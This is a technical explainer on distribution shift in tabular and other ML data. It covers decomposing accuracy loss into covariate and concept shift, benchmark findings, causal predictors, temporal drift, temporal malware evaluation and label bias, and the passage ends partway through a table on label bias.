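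A fair comparison of the two states has to use kinds of people who live in both. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). This density is small wherever either state has few people of that kind. With samples of equal size, the developer can approximate S by weighting each West Virginian by the domain classifier's probability that they come from Maryland, and each Marylander by the probability that they come from West Virginia. These weights never exceed 1, whereas q(x)/p(x) can produce very large ones.

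Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss on people with characteristics x in West Virginia and Maryland, and let E_S[·] mean an average over S. The increase in loss is then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

because the middle quantities cancel.

E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] measures how much the model's error changes when the mix of people changes but the relationship between their characteristics and employment stays as it was in West Virginia. It is large if Maryland has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted badly in West Virginia. The training data include such people, so giving them more weight in training may be enough to correct this part of the error.

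E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] measures how much the model's error changes when the people stay the same but the outcomes are Maryland's instead of West Virginia's. If this difference is large, people with identical census records have different chances of a job in the two states, which is concept shift. Reweighting the West Virginia data can't fix that. The developer needs either enough labelled data from Maryland to train a new model or another input that explains the difference.

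The term E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] measures the part of the performance drop that comes from people who are common in Maryland but rare or absent in West Virginia. If it is large, surveying those groups in particular and retraining may help. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between this term and the one for familiar but difficult cases is somewhat arbitrary, since both come from a change in p(x).

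In the Maryland example, concept shift accounted for a substantial part of the loss of accuracy. Cai and colleagues had caused the shift by leaving education out of the data. Marylanders are better educated on average than West Virginians, and education affects employment. When the researchers put education back in and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

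They tested the other two remedies by changing the mix of ages in the training data. A model trained only on people up to 25 was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar cases. Training on new samples from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely over-represented young people, more of the loss came from familiar cases, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These experiments tested the method on faults with known causes, whereas a developer with a real failure would have to guess which column was missing.

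The Maryland example also shows that whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables the data include. Suppose 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs in each of two states. If graduates make up 20% of one state and 50% of the other, the employment rates are 64% and 70%. This is pure covariate shift if the data include education, but without that column p(y|x) differs between the states, even though education and employment are related in the same way in both.

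### Concept shift in census and traffic data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used DISDE to measure which kind of shift does the most harm in practice. Their test collection, WhyShift, began with five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained 22 types of model in more than 86,000 configurations, usually on data from one place, and tested them on data from another. The table shows seven of their comparisons. R² measures how well a model's accuracy on the original population predicts its accuracy on the new one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

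| Prediction | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
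| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last of these shifts by resampling, because they found few natural examples dominated by covariate shift. In 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss. They suspect that missing variables are the reason. Economic and political conditions affect people's incomes and vary from place to place, but a census form doesn't record most of them.

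Where concept shift dominated, accuracy on the original population was a poor predictor of accuracy on a new one, as the R² column shows. The ranking of methods also changed from one pair of populations to the next, which makes it harder to choose between models.

A revision of the paper in August 2025 enlarged the collection to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift. Liu and colleagues also found that robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. The main robust method they tested, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data itself. But the developer has to pick that distance, and the kinds of change to guard against, without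 knowing what the new population is like. In the 2023 experiments, robust methods improved markedly when Liu and colleagues tuned their settings on data from the target population, but so did ordinary models based on decision trees.

### What TableShift adds, and where it disagrees

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task tests models on a population they were not trained on, such as pupils at new schools, people in another region or patients with a different type of insurance. The best tuned tree models lost between 1.25 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy. The smallest loss was in predicting income in a new region, and the largest was in predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly. Gardner and colleagues included only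 tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy, so these figures don't show how often models fail.

TableShift and WhyShift both found that no robust training method consistently beat the ordinary tree models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on the new populations. Some methods shrank the accuracy gap between the old and new populations, but they tended to do it by becoming less accurate on the old one. Reporting only the gap could make that loss of accuracy look like progress.

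The two studies' findings about the cause seem to conflict. In TableShift, the loss of accuracy rose with the change in the frequency of the outcome (a correlation of 0.71) and had no clear relation to concept shift. Much of the conflict is probably a matter of definition, because the two studies could classify the same event differently. Gardner and colleagues measured any change in p(y), whatever produced it, and p(y) usually changes when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes. DISDE, as Liu and colleagues used it, has no separate category for label shift. Label shift also alters p(y|x), as it did in the pneumonia outbreak, so DISDE would count at least part of it as concept shift.

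That doesn't settle everything. After allowing for outcome frequency, Gardner and colleagues suspected that covariate shift explained more of what was left than concept shift did, though they called this exploratory. The populations also differ, because models in WhyShift are mostly tested in new places, while many TableShift tasks test them on new social groups or institutions.

A second apparent conflict is easier to explain, because Gardner and colleagues pooled all the tasks and models, while Liu and colleagues looked at one task at a time, as a developer choosing a model would. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the old population predicted accuracy on the new one quite well, with a correlation of 0.81. But a task that is easy in one population is likely to be easy in the other, which would raise the pooled correlation.

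Newer models also lose accuracy on new populations. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that are pre-trained on large collections of tables and make predictions for a new table without further training. On three TableShift datasets, AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the new populations. Models that scored higher on the old population generally scored higher on the new one too, but their drops were no smaller.

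In one of the three datasets, on home-equity loans, the main change is in the share of borrowers who repay. Tree models lost 22.6 points of accuracy on this dataset in TableShift, while no foundation model's AUROC fell by more than 0.06. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but AUROC should fall less than accuracy because it does not depend on how often the outcome occurs.

### Why more of the same data may not help

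Adding training records that resemble a new population may recover little of the lost accuracy. If a Californian income model fails in Puerto Rico, its developer could add records of Californians with the ages, jobs and schooling typical of Puerto Rico. That would correct p(x), but the new records would still show what such people earn in California. Concept shift caused 89% of the 10.3-point loss, so even a perfect correction of p(x) would recover only about one point.

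Liu and colleagues had much more success by looking for where the relation between inputs and income had changed. They trained one model on each population, weighted both populations to their shared distribution of inputs, and fitted a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group helped more than adding 250 chosen at random from the whole island.

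The pattern also suggested that the data lacked a relevant column. These jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census. The loss shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same column made no significant difference when they applied the Californian model to South Dakota, so a column that reduces the loss in one new population may not help in another.

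Adding records from other places can make a model worse. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes this risk for medical data, where developers often enlarge a dataset by pooling records from several hospitals. Each new hospital adds patients, but its data also differ from those of the hospital where the model will be used. Pooling can still help if it adds groups that the original data lacked, so developers have to test a model trained on the pooled data on the target population.

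Adjusting for recorded characteristics also falls short outside machine learning. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another, after adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, income and politics. Although the laboratories had tried to follow identical procedures, the true result fell outside the predicted range too often, so those characteristics could not account for the differences between sites.

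Jin and colleagues found that, on a standard scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was often smaller than the difference in recorded characteristics (the covariate shift). An analyst could therefore use the covariate shift, which can be measured, to decide how wide a margin of error to allow for the unexplained difference. The researchers caution that this may not hold when sites recruit differently, for example if one tests students and another tests middle-aged people. Their studies also estimate the effects of experiments, so the rule may not carry over to the accuracy of a predictive model.

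### Training only on causes

If changes in p(y|x) cause much of the loss in accuracy, one remedy might be to use only inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable. Many researchers think causes of the outcome have this property. Smoking, for example, raises the risk of diabetes wherever people smoke. Health insurance is also associated with diabetes, because people with an expensive illness have a reason to buy it, but that association depends on the local insurance system and could vanish in a country that insures everybody. On this view, a model that uses smoking should stay more accurate in a new population than one that relies on insurance.

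Suppose the data include every direct cause of the outcome, and populations differ only in their inputs, while the process that turns causes into outcomes stays the same. The best predictor based on the causes then provably has the lowest possible worst-case error, however much the inputs change. Another predictor may still do much better on a population that has changed only a little.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses skin cancer to illustrate the drawback of predicting only from causes. Some symptoms may look different in people with another skin tone, while others look the same. A model restricted to the causes of cancer ignores all the symptoms, including those that look the same and are therefore reliable.

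Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, benefits and politics. They used published research to sort the inputs of each task. For diabetes, they classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They put obesity, diet and exercise in a wider set of arguable causes, because these can affect the risk of diabetes but can also change after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and insurance as effects. They then trained many kinds of models on each set of inputs and compared their accuracy on old and new populations.

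Models trained on all the inputs were the most accurate on both the old and the new populations in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models trained only on causes of the outcome did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. Accuracy also fell significantly less with all the inputs than with causes alone in seven tasks. The causes-only models had a smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they again just predicted the most common outcome.

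Five tasks included clear effects of the outcome, which are the least trustworthy inputs according to the theory. Adding them to the causes improved accuracy on the new population in all five. Training methods designed to find stable relations automatically, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguable causes.

Nastl and Hardt's test may not have met the conditions of the theorem behind causal methods. They agree that their results leave the theory intact, and say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold for data of this kind. Census forms and medical records omit many causes, and dropping more columns probably makes this worse, since an effect such as high blood pressure can carry information about unrecorded causes. Removing education from the West Virginian data created a concept shift in the same way.

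Nastl and Hardt also checked whether the result depended on how they had sorted the inputs. They moved single inputs in and out of the causal sets and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions were in the task about pupils' answers, where leaving out the skill that a question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study, improved accuracy at new schools. The main weakness of the evidence is that 14 of the 16 tasks come from TableShift, so the two studies are not independent evidence about new populations.

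Ordinary training may succeed partly because the best prediction for each case is the same in every population when populations differ only in how common each kind of case is. A model that comes close to that prediction in one population will then do so in the others. The best yes-or-no prediction can also stay the same under some concept shift. If a person's chance of employment falls from 80% to 60%, accuracy drops, but "employed" is still the best guess.

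Causal knowledge may be more useful to a developer who has a few labelled cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues study how to choose between k candidate sets of inputs using n labelled cases and linear regression. They prove that a developer can reliably identify the best set from these cases only if the candidates' errors on the new population differ by more than roughly log(k)/n. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the population has changed a lot. Nastl and Hardt mention two possible medical examples, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of computer system.

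### Images and text

Concept shift is probably less common in most images and text than in tables. Liu and colleagues argue that a row of census data leaves out much of what determines someone's income, whereas a photograph or a sentence usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A picture of a dog, for example, shows a dog in any country. They expect strong concept shift in images and text only when the labels are very noisy, though they did not measure it. In earlier work on images and question answering, including the rebuilt ImageNet test, models that did better on the original data generally did better on new data too, which fits their view.

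Some image datasets are more like tables in this respect. If a hospital labels X-rays using later blood tests, the label depends on facts the image may not show, so p(y|x) could easily differ between hospitals.

Even pure covariate shift is hard to repair in images. A domain classifier can often separate two sets of photographs almost perfectly by their lighting or camera, which leaves very few records with useful weights. A domain-adversarial neural network is instead trained to represent images so that the two sources are indistinguishable. Cai and colleagues examined one that classified land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. It reduced the loss from differences in the represented features but made the relation between those features and the correct label less stable, and overall it did no better than ordinary training.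 A model can therefore create concept shift internally by discarding information in the original image.

Ordinary training seems hard to beat on images too. Nastl and Hardt cite a large comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz in which no method designed for new populations systematically outperformed it. But they also cite promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals, so the case against training on causes is weaker for images than for tables.

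## How models lose accuracy as time passes

A model can become less accurate even if its code stays the same, because the people, instruments and habits that produce its data keep changing. Temporal stability is how well a model's performance holds up on later data. It depends on both the model and the data. The same method may stay accurate for years on one data stream but only for months on another, and two models may lose accuracy at quite different rates on the same stream. A claim that a model is stable therefore needs to specify a performance measure, a period and a tolerance, such as an AUROC that stays within 0.02 of its starting value for three years.

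A model can perform steadily but poorly. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used data on 1.35 million loans and measured stability by how much AUROC and calibration error changed from one year to the next. A model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUROC of 0.608 over the next nine years, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year. Recalibrating the old model annually improved its calibration on average but made its performance less steady. Nine yearly results are too few to measure steadiness reliably. The retrained model may also have had more loans to learn from, so ageing may not explain the whole gap in AUROC.

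### Four patterns of drift

Drift can be sudden, gradual, recurring or driven by an adversary. Any of these patterns can occur with covariate, label or concept shift, because the patterns describe when and why the data change, while the kinds of shift describe which part of p(x, y) changes.

Sudden drift happens when, for example, a hospital laboratory replaces a blood test with one that reads 10% higher on the same sample. A model that uses the test will immediately process every patient's results as if their blood had changed, and the old records will be misleading as training data until someone converts the readings. Gradual drift happens when, for example, a clinic's patients grow older on average by a few months each year. A developer who compares only neighbouring months may never notice, because the difference between them is so small, but comparing the latest month with the training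 data would reveal the change.

Seasons cause recurring drift. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle in models of flight delays and hospital waiting times, even though the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern and the models predicted less than an hour ahead. When a neural network was trained on three months of weather data, its errors followed a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, than when it was trained on a full year. Cycles can also be much shorter. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, found that a model of restaurant cooking times did markedly worse at certain times of day.

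Malware authors cause adversary-driven drift when they rewrite their programs to evade detectors. Deploying a better detector may speed up this drift because malware authors respond to it, whereas patients age regardless of a hospital's model. A model can also change the data it later receives when nobody is trying to defeat it, because people act on its predictions.

### Vela's simulated deployments

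Vela and colleagues studied how often ordinary models degrade when their data doesn't change dramatically. They trained a ridge regression (a linear model), a random forest, an XGBoost model and a neural network on each of 32 datasets from four sources.

| Source | What the models predicted | Datasets | Pairings with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | Flight departure delays | 15 | 60 |
| S&P 500 companies | Next day's closing share price | 11 | 44 |
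| Outpatient clinics of one hospital | Delays to patients' examinations | 4 | 16 |
| Weather in Basel | Next day's temperature and humidity | 2 | 8 |

For each of the 128 pairings, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random deployment date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then calculated the error ratio

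E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model's predictions of waiting times are typically off by 10 minutes when it is deployed and by 15 minutes a year later. Its mean squared error rises from about 100 to about 225, so the ratio is 2.25. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 2 means that the typical error has grown by only about 41%.

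Model performance degraded with age in 91% of the pairings. In some, the error rose slowly, while in others the model stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the median error stayed fairly steady but the gap between the better and worse simulations widened, so an average would have hidden the growing risk of a bad result.

The study can't establish what share of deployed models degrade, although its 91% figure is sometimes read that way. Nobody used these models to make decisions, and nobody maintained them, whereas a company might retrain or replace a failing model. The 128 pairings are also far from independent, so the evidence is closer to four case studies than to a survey of 128 models. Airports and share prices supply 104 of the pairings, and one storm can delay flights at many airports, just as one market crash can move all 11 shares. Each dataset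 also counts four times, once per type of model.

Vela and colleagues also selected the datasets in ways that affect the result. They required several years of complete records, good initial accuracy (an R² of 0.7 to 0.9) and no abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted. Excluding abrupt changes probably made degradation less common. They don't state how far the ratio had to rise before they counted a pairing as degraded, so the 91% may include increases too small to matter to a user.

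### Whether models can age without drift

Vela and colleagues call this loss of quality "AI aging" and argue that it differs from data drift. Some models in their study stayed accurate for years on data that clearly drifted. On one dataset, a ridge regression remained accurate while a neural network began to fail after about a year. They also started the simulated deployments at random dates, which they say minimises the effect of any overall trend.

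The first two observations show that drift doesn't always harm a model, and that the choice of model matters a lot. They don't show that a model can degrade without drift. The expected loss of a fixed model f at time t is

Σ p_t(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

where p_t is the distribution of cases at that time. The model and the loss function stay the same, so if p_t also stays the same, the sum has the same value on every date. Chance can make one test sample harder than another, but a systematic rise in error requires a change in p_t, which is what drift means. Random starting dates don't remove that change, because every test period still comes after its training period.

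Vela and colleagues checked for abrupt changes only in the outcome, so the inputs, or their relation to the outcome, could still have changed abruptly. Slow growth in the outcome can also make some models fail. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price higher than the highest one it was trained on. Once the real price passes that level, the error grows with every further rise, while a linear model may follow the trend. This limit might explain some of the sudden failures on smoothly growing data, though Vela and colleagues didn't test it.

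Their practical advice is sounder than their theoretical claim. A developer who retrains whenever the inputs drift will often replace a model that still works, while the same amount of drift may make a different model unusable. Measuring a model's actual errors shows whether it needs retraining.

### How random splits leak the future

A random split overstates future accuracy partly because the test set contains no cases from after the training period. It can also leak information that a deployed model would never have, as Rubachev and colleagues explain with a popular dataset on bicycle hire. The task is to predict from the time and the weather how many bicycles are in use. If a random 80% of the hours go into the training set, it will contain the hour before or the hour after for 96% of test hours. A model can then estimate demand at 3 p.m. on one Tuesday from demand at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m.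 that day, whereas a deployed model would have to predict that Tuesday from earlier data alone.

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data. Eleven had leaks. After setting aside datasets with this and other faults, they found 53 that could contain drift because the data were collected over time. Only 15 datasets had the timestamps needed to split them by date. For most of the others, researchers can't check how much a random split overstates a model's performance.

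They then built a benchmark, TabReD, from eight large industrial datasets with timestamps, covering tasks such as predicting loan defaults, grocery delivery times and house prices. They compared four types of model on time-based and random splits of the same size. The random splits generally gave better scores, and XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most of the datasets when the test data came from a later period. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may be better at exploiting leaks between neighbouring dates. If so, a random split could lead a developer to choose the wrong model and overestimate its performance.

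Two methods designed to resist distribution shift did no better on TabReD than an ordinary neural network. Robust methods were similarly disappointing on the shifts between places and institutions in TableShift and WhyShift.

### Malware detectors tested in time order

Malware detection shows how large the overstatement can be. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They kept malware at about 10% of the apps, in line with estimates for Android as a whole. The table shows each detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware the detector finds).

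| How the apps were split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, with all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Much of the difference arises because malware comes in families of closely related programs. When researchers mix the dates, the training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family in the test set, and the detector can recognise other members by their similarity to it. A detector in use encounters families that didn't exist when its developer trained it. If the malware and harmless apps come from different periods, a detector can also separate them by the Android functions they call, which differ between old and new apps, without learning anything about malware.

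An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline altogether. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised malware to 90% of both the training and test apps, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when tested in strict time order. But a program that labelled every app as malware would score about 0.95 on the same test, since its recall would be 100% and its precision 90%.

Later researchers have turned these lessons into rules. *DRMD* (2025) lists three: training apps must come before test apps, all the test apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. It also uses a measure that Pendlebury and colleagues introduced, the area under time, which averages a detector's score over successive test periods:

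AUT = [1/(N−1)] × Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2

Here P(k) is the score in period k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N−1. If a detector's F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, its area under time is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. A single number makes detectors easier to compare, but a detector that scored 0.6 every month would have the same area under time.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 for lack of data. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a tree-based model, trained on features such as the permissions an app requests.

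| Test period | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

AUROC fell much less than F1, so the detector could still rank apps fairly well after its fixed alarm threshold had stopped working. Choosing a new threshold might recover some of the lost F1, but it couldn't improve the ranking. Results also differed greatly between years, which the averages don't show.

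Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had. Android gains new functions, and ordinary developers adopt new tools and libraries. The list of features also came from 2013 apps, so the detector could not register functions that appeared later. Some of the loss in accuracy is probably due to ordinary software development rather than malware authors' attempts to evade detection.

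Updating a detector helps, but its performance may still decline. Kamol and colleagues tested a method that requests labels for 400 selected apps each month and retrains on them. Its score fell from 96 out of 100 in 2014 to 87 in 2016–2017 and 71 from 2018 onwards, which is still far better than leaving a detector alone. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury's work, also concludes that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

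*Moirae* (2026) describes a newer approach in which AI agents run an app, watch what it does and judge whether it is malicious, without training on labelled examples. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. However, the models behind the agents were probably trained on text written after 2021, which may discuss the malware in the test. If so, the comparison breaks the rule that training data must predate the test data. The system also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour starts only under conditions that the agents didn't create.

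### Why holding out the latest data can backfire

Developers usually train a model on one part of their data, use a second part, the validation set, to choose its settings and decide when to stop training, and keep a third for the final test. When the test data are more recent than the rest, it seems sensible to validate on the most recent of the remaining data, as TabReD does, because this imitates deployment.

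Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that the TabReD benchmark's way of choosing validation data can produce a worse model. When they kept TabReD's later test sets but chose the validation data at random from the whole earlier period, test scores improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods.

Holding out the latest data for validation creates a lag between the training data and deployment. Suppose a developer has data for 2024 and 2025 and will deploy a model in January 2026. If the developer validates on the last six months of 2025, the model is not trained on those months, although they probably resemble 2026 more than the earlier data do. In experiments with three methods, Cai and Ye moved the training period closer to the test period while keeping the validation and test sets the same, and performance improved by an average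 of 1.62%.

The validation set can also understate how much change to expect. In the example, the validation data start immediately after the training data, but the model's first real cases arrive six months later. Validation therefore favours settings that suit a smaller shift than the model will face. In a separate comparison, making the two gaps more alike improved performance by a further 0.59% on average.

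However, random validation made scores vary much more between repeated training runs, raising their standard deviation by an average of 154%. Cai and Ye therefore proposed training on the most recent data and validating on the oldest. In most of the datasets, the data changed about as much going back in time as going forward over the same interval, so old data can test whether a model copes with a shift about as large as the one it will face. This split improved scores by an average of 2.18%, almost the same as random validation, and raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

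The best data for building a model may differ from the best data for judging it. Cai and Ye always measured performance on later data, so their results don't justify using a random test set to predict future performance. A score on randomly chosen validation data would still be too optimistic as a forecast.

Cai and Ye also looked for signs that the neural networks had learned the cycles in their data. On a dataset of insurance quotes with yearly and weekly patterns, a simple network had learned little more than the difference between weekdays and weekends. They gave the models extra inputs of the form sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), where t is the date, T is the length of a cycle such as a week or a year, and k is a whole number. These inputs, which indicate where in each cycle a case falls, improved the simple network by 1.31%, but two more sophisticated networks by only 0.01% and 0.30%. Entering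 the date as a plain number didn't help.

### Which neural networks hold up best

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how much accuracy many kinds of neural network lose over time on three tasks. The task covering the longest period was to classify 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. For each possible final training year, Holzinger and Colletti trained each network on all portraits up to and including that year, then tested it on every year separately. A network's decay is its average accuracy on the last year of its training period minus its average accuracy on later years.

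| Network | Last training year | Later years | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 |
| Medium fully connected network | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on other images | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| DINOv3, pre-trained on other images | 66% | 58% | 8 |
| Small fully connected network | 69% | 62% | 7 |

A convolutional network is built to detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, while a fully connected network has no built-in assumptions about how pixels relate. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that networks with stronger built-in assumptions learn the details most distinctive of a period, such as those around the eyes, and lose accuracy fastest when those details change. They advise developers to consider both a model's initial accuracy and how long it must last between updates.

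The table supports a weaker conclusion. The convolutional network lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate on later years, 17 points ahead of the small fully connected network, which lost the least. A network whose accuracy starts close to the 50% expected from guessing has little to lose. The medium fully connected network lost almost as much accuracy as the convolutional one, even though it has no built-in assumptions about images. How well a network fits its training period may matter more than its design, and Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of design and size.

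Their argument is stronger over very long periods, because the networks' accuracies converged and eventually crossed as the gap between training and testing grew. The ranking also changed when networks predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. Recurrent networks, which read word by word, generally predicted later ratings better than simple networks that ignored word order. But when the training data ended in mid-2014, the recurrent networks did worse on the following years. In the third task, assigning scientific papers to subjects, most networks lost only about three points of AUROC, and the choice of network made little difference.

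The final training year mattered at least as much as the type of network. Every network trained on portraits up to 1944 was 8 to 25 percentage points less accurate on later years. Of the 21 networks trained up to 1978, 18 were more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself. The large convolutional network, for example, scored 86% on 1978 and 91% on later years. The portraits from 1978 were probably harder to classify, since the network itself had not changed.

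### Harder data or an outdated model

A fall in accuracy can mean that a model is out of date, or that the new cases are harder for any model. Retraining helps only with the first problem. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with one trained on data from the later period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, they calculate

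g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

and cap the ratio at 1. A model that is 72% accurate when a newly trained one would be 80% accurate has a ratio of 0.9, however accurate it was to begin with.

For the period around 1970, one model was 99% accurate on the yearbook portraits from its training period but only about 77% accurate on those from the following years. Its accuracy on the later portraits was about 90% of what newly trained models achieved, so those models must have been about 86% accurate. Of the 22 percentage points lost, roughly 13 therefore came from the later portraits being harder and only 9 from the model being out of date, so retraining could have recovered less than half of the loss.

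The same comparison can show that a model is outdated even when its error rate gives no reason to retrain it. Rubachev and colleagues found that errors on their loan-default dataset fell over time even as the data drifted away from the training set. They suggest that later outcomes had become easier to predict, and that a model trained on recent loans would have done better still.

Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model remains usable by counting the years until its ratio falls below a chosen level, which they set at 0.6 for satellite images of land use. A model that they updated until a given year and then left unchanged stayed above this level for an average of 5.1 years, while another with almost the same initial accuracy lasted 2.9 years. The level is lenient because it accepts a model with only 60% of the attainable accuracy, and a stricter level would shorten both periods.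 The ratio also depends on how good the newly trained model is. If the later period has too few labelled cases to train a good one, the old model will seem more up to date than it is.

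## Bias in labels, measurements and collection

If a hospital's records are systematically wrong about who is ill, a model trained on them will reproduce the error. The model can therefore be invalid even if the hospital recorded every patient in its region and saw no change in them for ten years. Any model retrained on newer records will reproduce the error too.

Bias enters data in four main ways. The label may be a proxy for the outcome that matters. An earlier decision, such as whether to test a patient, may determine whose outcome is recorded. An instrument may be less accurate for one group than for another. The way the data were collected may create a spurious pattern that a model can learn as a shortcut.

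### Random noise and systematic error

Random errors mostly cancel out as a dataset grows. If clerks make typing errors of about 10 points in either direction when they enter blood pressures, the average of 100 readings will typically be off by 1 point, and the average of 10,000 readings by 0.1. But if the cuff reads 5 points too low, the average will be 5 points too low, however many readings there are.

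Yes-or-no labels are slightly more complicated. Let p be the true probability that a patient with a given record is ill, and suppose clerks enter the wrong label with probability e, whoever the patient is. The probability that the record says "ill" is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If every label has the same probability e of being wrong, a patient with true risk p is labelled positive with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. This probability rises with p as long as e is below 0.5, so with enough data a model can still rank patients correctly. Its risk estimates will be wrong, because an error rate of 10% turns a true risk of 20% into 26%, but anyone who knows e can correct them.

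Suppose doctors never mislabel patients in group A but miss a fraction f of the ill patients in group B. If a patient in group B has a true probability of illness p, the recorded probability is (1 − f)p. When f is 0.2, a patient in group B with a 60% risk appears to have a 48% risk and ranks below a patient in group A with a 50% risk. More data from the same doctors won't correct the ranking.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of error with leaving a group out of the training data altogether. In eight comparisons, they trained ordinary models on altered data and tested them on unaltered data. The table shows five of these. Each figure is the share of the advantaged group's positive cases that the model found minus the same share for the disadvantaged group, in percentage points.

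| Task (disadvantaged group) | Original data | Group absent | 20% of its positives relabelled negative | All its positives relabelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays (women) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions (darker skin) | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| High income (women) | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income (unmarried people) | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Employment (people who are not White) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

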